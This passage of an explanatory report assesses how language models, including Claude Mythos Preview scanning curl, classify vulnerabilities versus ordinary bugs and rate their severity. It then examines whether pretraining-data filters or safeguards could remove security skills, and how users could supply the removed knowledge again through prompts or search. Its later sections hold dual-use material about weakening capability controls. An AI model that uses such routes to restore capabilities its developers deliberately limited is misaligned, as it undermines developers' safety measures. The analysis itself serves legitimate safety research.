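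These 45 people might also have classified the flaw correctly if someone had pointed it out. Researchers could test this by describing each defect to programmers, telling them who uses the program and what each user may do, and asking only whether the defect is a vulnerability. Few of the mistakes would then come from misunderstanding the code, and almost none from inattention. None of these studies used such a test.

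## How well language models tell vulnerabilities from bugs

Most published scores for language models combine finding defects with classifying them. Classification is easiest to judge when people who know the program check the label a model gave each defect it listed. Curl's developers did this in May 2026 for a scan by Claude Mythos Preview.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

In his blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg, says someone else with access to the model ran it on about 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report of five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one, with low severity. The team called another "just a bug" and rejected the other three because curl's documentation already describes those shortcomings. The report also explained about twenty defects that the model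 had labelled as ordinary bugs, and barely any of these were false positives.

The model was therefore much better at recognising defects than vulnerabilities. Only one of its five vulnerability labels held up. Stenberg mentions no vulnerability among the twenty bugs, so the model is not known to have mislabelled a vulnerability as an ordinary bug.

Stenberg has since published the full report under his username, bagder (2026), as *curl security review log*. It gives the model's reasons for all five findings:

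| Finding | Model's severity | How the model checked it | Accepted as a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some builds ignore settings that restrict a proxy's certificates | Low | Ran a test | No |
| Reusing an SSH connection skips the check on the server's identity | None of its own; filed with the next finding | Read the code | No |
| Reusing an SSH connection ignores which user's key the new transfer specifies | Medium | Ran a test | No |
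| Reusing a connection that switched to encryption ignores the new transfer's encryption settings | Low to medium | Read the code | Yes, low severity |
| Threads share a list of encryption-only sites without locking it | Medium | Read the code | No |

The accepted flaw concerns STARTTLS, a command that switches an unencrypted connection, such as one to a mail server, to an encrypted one. curl saves time by keeping connections open for later transfers. Before reusing a connection, it compared the two transfers' encryption settings only for protocols that are encrypted from the start. Suppose a program makes one transfer with certificate checks off, and an attacker on the network impersonates the mail server. If the program then requests a second transfer with the checks on, curl could reuse the attacker's connection without checking any certificate. The advisory, curl's *wrong STARTTLS connection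 reuse* (2026), credits Mythos and notes that the flaw would probably have occurred in another programming language too.

The model had recommended reporting this flaw last of the five and had checked it only by reading, while two of the rejected findings came with working demonstrations. In one, a test server accepted only Alice's key, but a transfer using Bob's key succeeded because curl reused Alice's connection. The demonstration proved that curl behaves this way, but that was not enough to make the behaviour a vulnerability.

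Before recording a finding, the model had to confirm five things: that the dangerous value came from outside input, that no earlier check stopped it, that the variable's type did not rule it out, that a normal build could reach the code, and that it could state the consequence exactly. These checks cover reachability and effect, but not whether the behavior contradicted anything curl had promised its users. The three findings that contradicted no such promise passed all five checks.

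The model did apply some of curl's rules, including the disclosure policy's rule that anyone who controls the command line is trusted. On that basis, it put four real bugs outside the threat model. One was a signed overflow that occurs when a user asks for a range of numbered web addresses ending at 2⁶³ − 1, because curl then adds 1 to the largest number it can hold. The model called this overflow a bug and gave the right reason. The overflow closely resembles the retry-delay overflow that the NVD first scored at 9.8. The model also withdrew one security finding because a single application controlled both transfers involved.

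The model first read about 64,000 lines of curl's code file by file and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. It then sorted curl's 188 published CVEs into eight classes and searched for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code, which produced three of the five findings. Extending the method produced the other two. Knowledge of past vulnerabilities helped the model find defects, at least in a program whose developers had already removed most of the easy ones.

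The model noted that each of its five findings matched a past curl CVE, but four of them were not vulnerabilities, so the past CVEs were a poor guide to labelling the findings. In 2023 the project had given a CVE number to an earlier flaw in the reuse of SSH connections, and the model showed that the repair did not work. A human reviewer with the same list of CVEs might well have expected the maintainers to accept that finding too. Five findings are also very few, and the person who directed the scan may have influenced the result as much as the model did.

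### Reports that reach maintainers

The Linux kernel's developers had the same problem on a larger scale. In April 2026 Tarreau proposed rules for AI-assisted reports because reports that nobody had checked by hand often lacked context and speculated about the impact. Reports typically met the kernel's standards when their senders had verified the problem and the proposed fix. By 13 May, according to his exchange with Kroah-Hartman, his draft included the statement that many AI-generated reports show no understanding of the kernel's threat model and "go to great lengths inventing theoretical consequences".

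Tarreau's patches were about to add a document describing that threat model, but the people and models behind the reports that prompted the complaint didn't have one to consult. Some of the poor judgment may also have been the senders', since a person decided to send each report. Tarreau gave no figures.

In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg writes that curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the rate of 2024, more than one a day, and that their quality was far higher than before. He credits researchers who use AI well. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN678* (2026), a copy of curl's June advisories, lists twelve vulnerabilities. A researcher at Aisle, a company whose AI tool had also scanned curl, reported at least four of them. One of the four was a medium-severity double free, a memory error of the kind the Mythos scan had not found.

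Over eight to ten months, scans with Aisle's tool and two others led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl and, by Stenberg's estimate, a dozen or more CVEs. Roughly one fix in twenty was for a vulnerability. When so few bugs are vulnerabilities, even a fairly accurate model will raise many false alarms. If 10 of 200 defects are vulnerabilities, a model that correctly labels 90% of vulnerabilities and 90% of ordinary bugs will flag 9 vulnerabilities and 19 ordinary bugs, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

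### Sorting bug reports

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction*, Soltaniani, Razzaq and Ghafari (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash only the text of bug reports from five projects and asked which reports concerned security. As in the Cisco study, somebody had already noticed each problem.

| Average over five projects | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
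|---|---|---|
| Security reports that the model caught | 23% | 74% |
| Ordinary reports that it wrongly flagged | 5% | 18% |
| Flagged reports that did concern security | 26% | 22% |

Gemini flagged reports as security issues much more often than GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 missed most of the security reports, and its flags were correct only slightly more often than Gemini's. If the models had differed only in their threshold for flagging a report, GPT-4.1's flags should have been noticeably more reliable.

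The effect of rarity is clearest for Chromium, where only 437 of the 20,970 test reports concerned security. Gemini flagged 91% of these, about 398. It also flagged 19% of the rest, about 3,900 ordinary reports, so only about one in eleven flagged reports concerned security. A team that read only the flagged reports would still have far less to read, about 4,300 reports instead of nearly 21,000, but would miss about 40 vulnerabilities.

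A far smaller model did better on Chromium after training on the project's earlier reports. DistilGPT-2, which has about 82 million parameters, caught 79% of the security reports, and 84% of the reports it flagged were security reports. A model this small is unlikely to contain much information about attacks or programs. It probably learned which kinds of report Chromium's staff had marked as security problems, although it may also have picked up incidental patterns in their wording. On the other four projects, each with only 500 earlier reports, it caught at most 10% of the security reports.

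GPT-4.1 and Gemini received a general definition instead. The prompt defined a security report as one about a vulnerability and gave "null pointer" as its first example. Under Chromium's current rules, a null-pointer crash at a fixed offset is an ordinary bug, so a model that followed the prompt would mislabel such a report. The definition, rather than the models, may therefore have caused some of the false alarms. Both models date from the first half of 2025, before Mythos Preview.

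### Rating severity

Most of the evidence on severity shows that models rate flaws as more severe than people do. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) had eight models rate 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays people for reporting vulnerabilities in AI software. The researcher who filed each report and the software's supplier had already agreed on a CVSS score for it. The models were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, two sizes of LLaMA-3.1, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B.

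The best model assigned the right severity level, such as medium or high, to 49.58% of the reports. Answering "medium" every time would have scored 39.17%. At least 45% of the scores were too high for every model and prompt. When the prompt included a worked example, no model identified more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Only one report had a severity of "none", and no model identified it. Nearly all the reports described real vulnerabilities, so the study tests how well models rate the severity of vulnerabilities more than how well they distinguish vulnerabilities from bugs.

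Feng and colleagues read the models' explanations for a few reports and found three recurring mistakes. One was counting harm that a report only suggested. For example, one report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and its writer added that this might allow the attacker to plant a login key. The agreed score included no loss of confidentiality because the flaw itself disclosed nothing, but every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss of confidentiality as high.

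Another mistake was to treat severe damage as proof that an attack had crossed a security boundary. In an example from the CVSS specification, an attacker can use a flaw in Microsoft Word to damage all of a computer's system files. Under the specification, this does not cross a boundary, because the same authority governs Word and the files. All eight models answered that it does. The third mistake was to assume the worst when a report left something out, as the NVD did with curl's retry delay.

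A low score is harder to justify than a high one, just as ruling out an exploit is harder than demonstrating one. Reports seldom contain the evidence for a low score. Following a possible attack further than the report does is not always a mistake, since an attacker will do so too. Zou and colleagues found high-risk kernel bugs by looking past the first error. CVSS, however, asks assessors to stop at what the report supports.

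Most of these eight models are old, and some are small enough to run on a supplier's own computers. Feng and colleagues tested two current models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports. One report described a website that let a user change an account's email address without entering the password. Opus 5.5 scored the flaw 6.1 and reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the report had not claimed. On the Word example, a current model answered correctly, but it may have memorized the answer from the specification.

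People disagree about severity too. Huntr scored the email flaw 8.1 and the NVD scored it 3.5, and the two sources differed on three of the four reports. The curl project gives a low rating to the STARTTLS flaw that Mythos found, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8286* rates it "Important" because it could expose data that people rely on STARTTLS to protect. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue, gives it 8.1. A model that matched one of these ratings would be wrong by another, so some of the 50% that the best model got "wrong" may be defensible.

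A wider test of security knowledge suggests that models are better at recalling facts than at applying them. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Mini versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 on tasks at six levels, from remembering facts to evaluating designs and creating secure systems. All five did well at recalling facts and identifying known vulnerabilities, but much worse at evaluating and creating. The paper also catalogues 51 recurring misconceptions. The harder tasks were often longer and more open-ended, so the decline may partly reflect difficulty with large projects. The study does not include Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 5.5.

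### Why many benchmarks cannot answer the question

Many tests require a model to classify a single function as vulnerable or not. For `print_label`, the function with the 32-byte buffer, the right answer depends on who chooses the label. Risse and Böhme have objected to such benchmarks because a function often can't be classified definitively without its callers. A model that answers "vulnerable" may be marked correct because the function came from a program where a stranger could reach it, even though the model was never given that information.

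*Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (Mhatre, Nader and colleagues, 2025) includes a function much like `print_label`, in a C++ program that copies its first command-line argument into a fixed-size buffer without checking the length. ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 and LLaMA 4 all flagged the danger. As with `print_label`, whether this is a vulnerability depends on whose rights the program runs with. The prompt asked for errors "or vulnerabilities" in one list, so the models never had to label the flaw as one or the other. That is reasonable in a study of finding bugs, but its scores don't measure how well models tell vulnerabilities from other bugs.

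A model may also rely on clues unrelated to how the code behaves. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 2,000 small Java programs, then tested the models again after renaming the variables, methods and classes, which does not change whether a program is vulnerable. The paper measures accuracy by F1, which combines the share of vulnerabilities caught with the share of alarms that are right, and is 1 for a perfect result.

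| Model | F1 with original names | F1 after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| o3-mini | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Deepcoder (14B) | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The changes are small, and the better models mostly kept their accuracy, so names explain only a little of their success. A more serious weakness is that some models reported vulnerabilities too readily. On the original programs, GPT-4o caught essentially all the vulnerable ones, but 41% of its alarms were false. When the researchers also had GPT-4o explain warnings from an ordinary code-checking tool, its explanations implied a real vulnerability even when the warning was false. The prompt had presented each warning as a detected vulnerability, and Johnson and colleagues suggest asking the model to check the warning first.

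### Which step goes wrong

Sorted by the steps of triage, the mistakes fall mostly at the trust boundary and at exploitability:

| Evidence | Mistake | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on curl | Treated three documented shortcomings as broken promises | Boundary |
| AI-written reports to the kernel | Ignored whom the kernel trusts | Boundary |
| AI-written reports to the kernel | Invented consequences | Exploitability |
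| Feng and colleagues | Took severe damage for a crossed boundary | Boundary |
| Feng and colleagues | Assumed the worst about who could call a library | Reachability |
| Feng and colleagues | Counted suggested harm as part of the flaw | Exploitability |
| Johnson and colleagues | Changed some answers when only names changed | Effect |

The evidence suggests that models have the most trouble judging the boundary, particularly the strongest model. Mythos Preview traced data through curl accurately enough that its bug reports contained almost no false positives, and its known mistakes were about what curl promises. Its instructions may partly explain this contrast, because they required proof that the code was reachable and had a definite effect, but not that it broke a rule. A scan that required proof of all three might have reported fewer vulnerabilities.

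The evidence about this boundary also comes mostly from maintainers, who quickly notice reports that ignore their rules. They cannot see vulnerabilities that a model dismissed and never reported, so models could be making that mistake more often than these cases suggest. In a test where researchers could count such errors, GPT-4.1 missed about three-quarters of the security reports.

### Whether the models lacked the rules

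Models may misjudge bugs because they haven't been given the project's rules. The kernel complaint fits this explanation, because the kernel's threat model was not yet in the documentation. So does the success of DistilGPT-2, which had thousands of Chromium's past decisions to learn from. When the rule was explicit, as with curl's command line, Mythos Preview applied it correctly.

Models sometimes gave the wrong verdict even when they had access to the relevant rule. A model given long documents still has to find the sentence that settles the case. The model that scanned curl compared the code with the project's documentation, yet it reported shortcomings that the documentation described, and curl's team rejected them. Claude Opus 5.5 had the CVSS specification available when it wrongly scored the account takeover that nobody had claimed.

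A lack of security knowledge explains these mistakes even less well. Opus 5.5 needed knowledge of how attackers use password resets to connect a changed email address to a stolen account. Feng and colleagues observe that a stronger model is better at constructing plausible attacks, so more knowledge of attacks can make this kind of overestimate worse. However, all these models were presumably trained on a great deal of text about security, so their mistakes don't show how a model without that training would perform.

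The most direct test would give one model the same bugs twice, once with a short threat model in the prompt and once without. Feng and colleagues came close by having a model rewrite each of their four reports under fixed headings, including the affected component and the authority it ran under, who controlled the input, what the flaw gave an attacker, what the writer merely claimed, and what remained unknown. For the email flaw, Opus 5.5's score fell from 6.1 to 4.2, closer to the NVD's 3.5 but further from Huntr's 8.1. An earlier rewrite, which stated that the report did not claim a takeover, had lowered the score to 2.4. That one sentence therefore moved the score by almost two points, so the person who writes the context can strongly influence the result.

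Three of the four reports were about library code. When the prompt allowed unanswered questions, both Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 left open where the attacker would be and what privileges the attack would need, with or without the rewriting. This was right, because neither the code nor the report showed who would call the library, although its maintainers could have explained that in a sentence.

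## What a filter on training data could remove

A filter on training data would remove some of the security writing that all those models were presumably trained on. It could weaken a model's ability to tell vulnerabilities from other bugs without weakening its ability to program, but only if the first ability depends on text that the filter can identify and that isn't needed for learning to program.

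### Knowledge used at each step

The table sorts the knowledge that each step required in the cases so far. The last column estimates what a filter could remove, which depends on how much ordinary text repeats the same knowledge.

| Step | Knowledge | Where it appears outside security writing | Could a filter remove it without harming coding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the boundary | Who runs the program, with what rights, and what its maintainers promise | Manual pages, documentation on accounts and permissions, the project's own documents | No |
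| Tracing the input | What the code does between the input and the defect | Source code, tests, language manuals | No |
| Effect of a memory error | Which operations are undefined, what compilers do with them, how programs arrange memory | Language standards, compiler documentation, courses on operating systems | No |
| Effect of a memory error | That one stray byte can be enough to take over a program | Rarely | Probably |
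| Effect of a logic flaw | Owners and permissions, and how a database separates values from commands | Web tutorials, database manuals | No |
| Effect of a logic flaw | That a stranger can learn a secret from response times | Manuals for a few library functions, such as PHP's `hash_equals()` | Partly |
| Exploitability | How attackers arrange memory and get round defences | Rarely | Probably |
| Exploitability | Which kinds of flaw have mattered before | Bug trackers, notes on repairs, comments in code | Partly |

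A filter strict enough to hide the behaviour of `strcpy` would have to discard C manuals, textbooks and most C programs, leaving the model with little knowledge of C. A practical filter could mostly remove only knowledge of how serious a bug's effects can become and where flaws tend to occur. Losing that knowledge would still change some of the model's judgements about whether a bug is a vulnerability. One example is the null-pointer flaw in Linux's TUN driver, which can look like an ordinary crash.

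People who build language models for security work treat a lot of ordinary documentation as security material. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model trained to assist security staff. Its curated training set has about 150 million tokens, more than half of them from manuals and short guides for command-line programs, including 7,608 Unix manual pages. A second collection has 700 million tokens, and about three-quarters of those come from computing tutorials and RFCs, the documents that specify internet protocols. A filter that removed everything useful to a security analyst would also remove these manuals, tutorials and protocol specifications.

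The vulnerability catalogues are much easier to isolate. In the RedSage data, MITRE's list of weaknesses comes to about 1.6 million tokens and the National Vulnerability Database to about 60 million. Their entries follow fixed formats and carry identifiers such as CWE-787, which a simple text search can find. But the same information also appears in news articles, bug reports and notes on fixes, often without an identifier.

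### How developers pick out security text

Suryanto and colleagues needed far more text than they could choose by hand, so they trained a classifier to recognise writing about cybersecurity. They used forum posts and research papers as examples and took the labels from forum categories, tags and keywords. The classifier therefore learned to recognise what people label as security, which is not quite the same as text that teaches someone to attack a program. On web articles it had not seen, 93.8% of those it flagged were about security, and it flagged 90.2% of all the security articles.

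They ran it over FineWeb, a collection of 17.2 trillion tokens of web text from 2013 to 2024. It flagged about 125 million documents containing 89.8 billion tokens, or half a percent of the whole. They kept the flagged text in order to train on it, but a developer could use the same classifier to throw that text away. If its accuracy on the web matched its accuracy in the test, the amount of security text it missed would be

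(0.938 × 89.8 ÷ 0.902) − (0.938 × 89.8) ≈ 9 billion tokens.

That isn't much less than the 11.7 billion tokens of web text, some of it on general subjects, that RedSage trained on.

False alarms could make up a larger share of flagged pages on the web than they did in the test. The published rates imply that about one in six test articles concerned security. On the web the share is probably nearer one in 200, so the classifier would have far more ordinary pages to flag by mistake for each page about security.

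Keyword lists need less computation but are less accurate. Foundation AI, a group at Cisco, used one to measure how much security material is in common post-training datasets, which are collections of example requests and answers that developers use after pretraining to teach a model to follow instructions. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of 795 terms, such as "encryption" and "SQL injection", along with patterns that match CVE numbers. Seventeen of the terms, including "sandbox", "policy", "secure", "DOS" and "C2", caused so many false positives that the group stopped counting matches for them. The list also missed security text in other languages, so the group left non-English requests out of its analysis. A filter built on the same list would leave that text in the training data.

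Even without the 17 words, the keywords flagged too much in some datasets. In OpenOrca, a set of 4.2 million requests, they matched 37,451, but the group's estimate was 8,555 after a classifier had also checked the requests. In the much smaller Alpaca dataset, the two figures were 172 and 168, so the error rate depends heavily on what else is in the dataset.

The group's examples of security content include a request for a poem in which security controls guard a fortress. Another example is a Java exercise in which the student has to reject weak passwords, mix a random value called a salt into the user's password, and store the result as a hash, a code that is hard to reverse. The exercise matched the terms "hashing", "password strength", "salting" and "security". The poem could be removed from a model's training data without harm, but exercises like the Java one teach programmers to write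 safe code. A model that had seen none of them might pass most coding tests and still write code that stores passwords unprotected.

Security questions can also resemble ordinary programming questions. Weerawardhena and colleagues searched the datasets for text similar to the questions in security tests, using a measure that places texts on related subjects close together. One test question asked what could go wrong if a developer used `==` to compare two strings in a security check. The search matched it with a beginner's question about the difference between `==` and `===` in JavaScript. The group then raised the similarity threshold to exclude weak matches like this one. Someone building a filter could do the same, but the filter would then let more security text through.

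### What filters have removed in biology and medicine

The most thorough published tests of filtering concern other subjects. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. They used a larger language model to compile a list of terms from 24,453 biology papers. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A less strict filter passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

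The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed biology when they had to rate each possible answer separately. The researchers chose this format because models can beat chance on the original multiple-choice test without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while chance is 25%. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense.

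Filtering also proved hard to undo. The researchers trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still recovered little of the knowledge. A few hundred steps of such training usually restored knowledge that earlier methods had suppressed after pretraining.

Anthropic's own filter had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions related to such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The filter therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

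(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

Performance on code did not drop significantly, but the test measured only how well the model predicted existing programs, without having it write any.

Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier, which used the large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.96 on the F1 measure when it sorted artificial documents. But when they added it to the filter as a second check on real documents, the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A classifier for security text, like the one for RedSage, may therefore also make a poor filter despite good test results.

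Rathi and Radford filtered out single tokens, because an otherwise harmless document may contain a few words of unwanted material. They tried to remove medical content and keep biology. Their classifier used the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

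In Rathi and Radford's largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens harmed prediction of medical text as much as cutting the computing power for pretraining about 7,000-fold. Removing whole documents was equivalent to about a 30-fold cut. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their ability in biology but had no measurable effect on subjects less related to medicine. Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models, though Rathi and Radford warn that this could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. They cite GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents and which learned some French from short quotations in them.

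None of these three experiments removed writing about security from the training data, and they mostly tested whether a model could recall facts. Judging a bug report requires applying facts to a program, so the results carry over only if that judgment depends on facts that are as easy to separate from the rest of the training data as the facts in these experiments.

### Why program semantics is harder to remove

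*Deep Ignorance* offers a reason why filtering training data works on some things and fails on others. When other researchers filtered out toxic language, their models sometimes became easier to provoke into harmful answers. A model can be rude without precise knowledge, but answering the biology questions requires precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. One question is about which mutations researchers observed when a strain of bird flu spread through the air between mammals. A model can't work out the answer without training on the papers that report it.

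Program semantics is precise too, but it is spread across many documents. Every working C program is an example of how C behaves, and a model that has learned to predict programs must have learned much of that behavior. A programmer can also derive some rules from others, and doesn't need to have read about a particular overflow to see that 33 bytes do not fit into a 32-byte buffer. A filter would have to remove arithmetic or arrays to keep a model from reaching that conclusion.

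Shared vocabulary also makes filtering harder. Medicine and biology have many words in common, and token filtering still removed some of the models' knowledge of biology. The processor instructions among the keywords in *Mark, Don't Erase* suggest that security and programming overlap even more. Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier looks for text *about* a subject, while some text improves a skill without being about it. A page on integer arithmetic in C may not mention attackers, but it teaches what someone needs to understand an overflow like the one in curl's retry delay.

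The facts about attacks, such as the danger of one stray byte, are more like the biology, in that people learned them by trying and wrote about them in a fairly small body of text. A filter might well remove the details, such as how to arrange the kernel's memory so that an out-of-bounds read returns a chosen address. The general lesson that small memory errors can be dangerous would be harder to remove, because programming tutorials repeat it as a warning.

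The filtered medical models' internal values still distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model's did, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model trained without security writing might similarly recognise that a report concerns security but be worse at telling one kind of attack from another. The comparison is loose, though, because separating two branches of medicine requires medical knowledge, while much of the evidence that separates a vulnerability from a bug is in the program and its documentation, which the filter would not remove.

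### RedSage, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7

Training a model on more security text is the reverse of filtering it out, and gives some idea of what a model learns from it. Suryanto and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, a general model, and further training on their curated documents alone raised its average score on nine sets of security questions from 80.8% to 84.5%. Most of the gain came from two of the nine sets. In one, the model had to match a CVE description to the right type of weakness, and its score rose from 63.5% to 78.6%. Six of the other scores changed by two points or less.

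The curated documents include MITRE's list of weakness types, so a large gain in naming those types is unsurprising. A filter could plausibly remove this kind of knowledge. But every description in that test was of a published vulnerability, so the test didn't measure whether the model could recognize one. The starting model had also been trained on 36 trillion tokens, probably including plenty of security writing, so the small gains elsewhere may only mean that it had little left to learn.

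Anthropic's recent models provide indirect evidence about what a model can do without special security training. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes it as a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributes its security skills mainly to its greater general ability. Opus 5 is better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at security work, including identifying vulnerabilities. It remains well behind another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, at exploiting them, although the two are comparable on many tests of other skills.

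One would expect this pattern if finding flaws depends mostly on understanding programs and exploiting them takes something more. It also fits the earlier steps of triage, where judging exploitability required the most knowledge of attacks. But Mythos 5 may simply be better at long, difficult tasks, or it may have had more practice writing exploits, and neither explanation involves the two models' pretraining data.

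Opus 5 does not test the effect of filtering, because Anthropic does not report removing security writing from its training data. Anthropic says it trained the model on public web text, among other sources, and that its data cleaning included removing duplicates and classifying documents. Like Mythos Preview, the model may have had thousands of vulnerability reports in its training data without receiving any special training in security. Finding and exploiting a flaw also differs from judging whether it breaks a rule, as the false alarms in the curl scan showed.

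Anthropic experimented with reducing certain security skills, while leaving others alone, when it trained an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, still rose to 64.3%, from 53.4% for Opus 4.6. The Decoder doesn't describe the method, which may not have involved the pretraining corpus. It also reports no score for security skills, so it is unclear whether the attempt reduced those skills while coding improved or had little effect on either.

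Anthropic's safeguards on Opus 5 now let every user search source code for vulnerabilities but block the same search in compiled programs. Attackers are more likely to need to search compiled programs because they often lack the source code. A filter on training data could hardly separate these two uses, since they rely on much of the same knowledge. Rathi and Radford accept that filters are hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses. They suggest a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users.

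### Whether a prompt can replace what a filter removes

A filter removes information from a model's training data, but users can supply some of that information again in a prompt. For example, someone who wants a filtered model to sort kernel bugs can paste in the Linux kernel's threat model, which is short enough to fit easily, and a definition of a vulnerability. If telling vulnerabilities from other bugs takes only program semantics and a statement of the rules, the model then has enough information to do so despite the filter.

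*Deep Ignorance* tested whether models trained on filtered data could use information about the removed subject when it was in the prompt. The researchers had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write biology questions from the summaries of 1,000 scientific papers, then put each question to their own models with and without its summary. The filtered models answered well when they had the summary. A different defence, which disrupts a model's internal handling of a subject after pretraining, stopped the models from using the summaries. But no defence worked when the researchers both trained a model further on the removed subject and gave it the summary.

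Those questions were easy for anyone who had the summary, which contained the answers, but a threat model doesn't contain the answer for a particular bug report. Somebody has to work out which of its sentences applies and whether the program breaks it, and unfiltered models have got this wrong even when given the rules. A filtered model might do worse, if models learn to apply such rules by reading thousands of past decisions. It might also do just as well, since the mistakes of unfiltered models don't seem to come from reading too little about attacks.

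The stronger case for the filter is that knowing a rule is not enough to know where to look for violations. A threat model may include the rule that strangers must not learn a secret token, but unless it also mentions response times, nothing in particular would prompt a model trained without material on timing leaks to check them. Human reviewers had a similar problem: most of those who had missed the unchecked number still missed it after being told that the code contained a vulnerability. Catalogues of past flaws show where to look, and a filter could remove at least the catalogues.

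A user can put those back too. In the RedSage data, the average entry in MITRE's list of weaknesses is about 1,200 tokens long, so a program could give a model one entry at a time and ask whether the code has that weakness. A model with a search tool could look the entries up itself. *Deep Ignorance* accepts that search weakens a filter, but argues that a model then adds little, because a person could run the same search. That argument is less convincing for software, because a person with MITRE's list still has to compare it with perhaps hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and a model makes that comparison much easier.

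Knowing where to look matters much less for a bug that someone has already described. The report identifies the faulty line and what happens there, and the triager has to decide who could trigger the bug and what they would gain. A filter would probably do the most damage to the judgment of what they would gain. Knowledge of how to turn a doubtful crash into an exploit is in long technical accounts of particular attacks, if anyone has written it down at all, and nobody has condensed it into a few pages that a user could paste into a prompt.

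A model without that knowledge would probably classify some dangerous crashes as harmless. It might also raise fewer false alarms, because it would be less likely to add an attack that wasn't in the report, as Opus 5.5 did with the email flaw.
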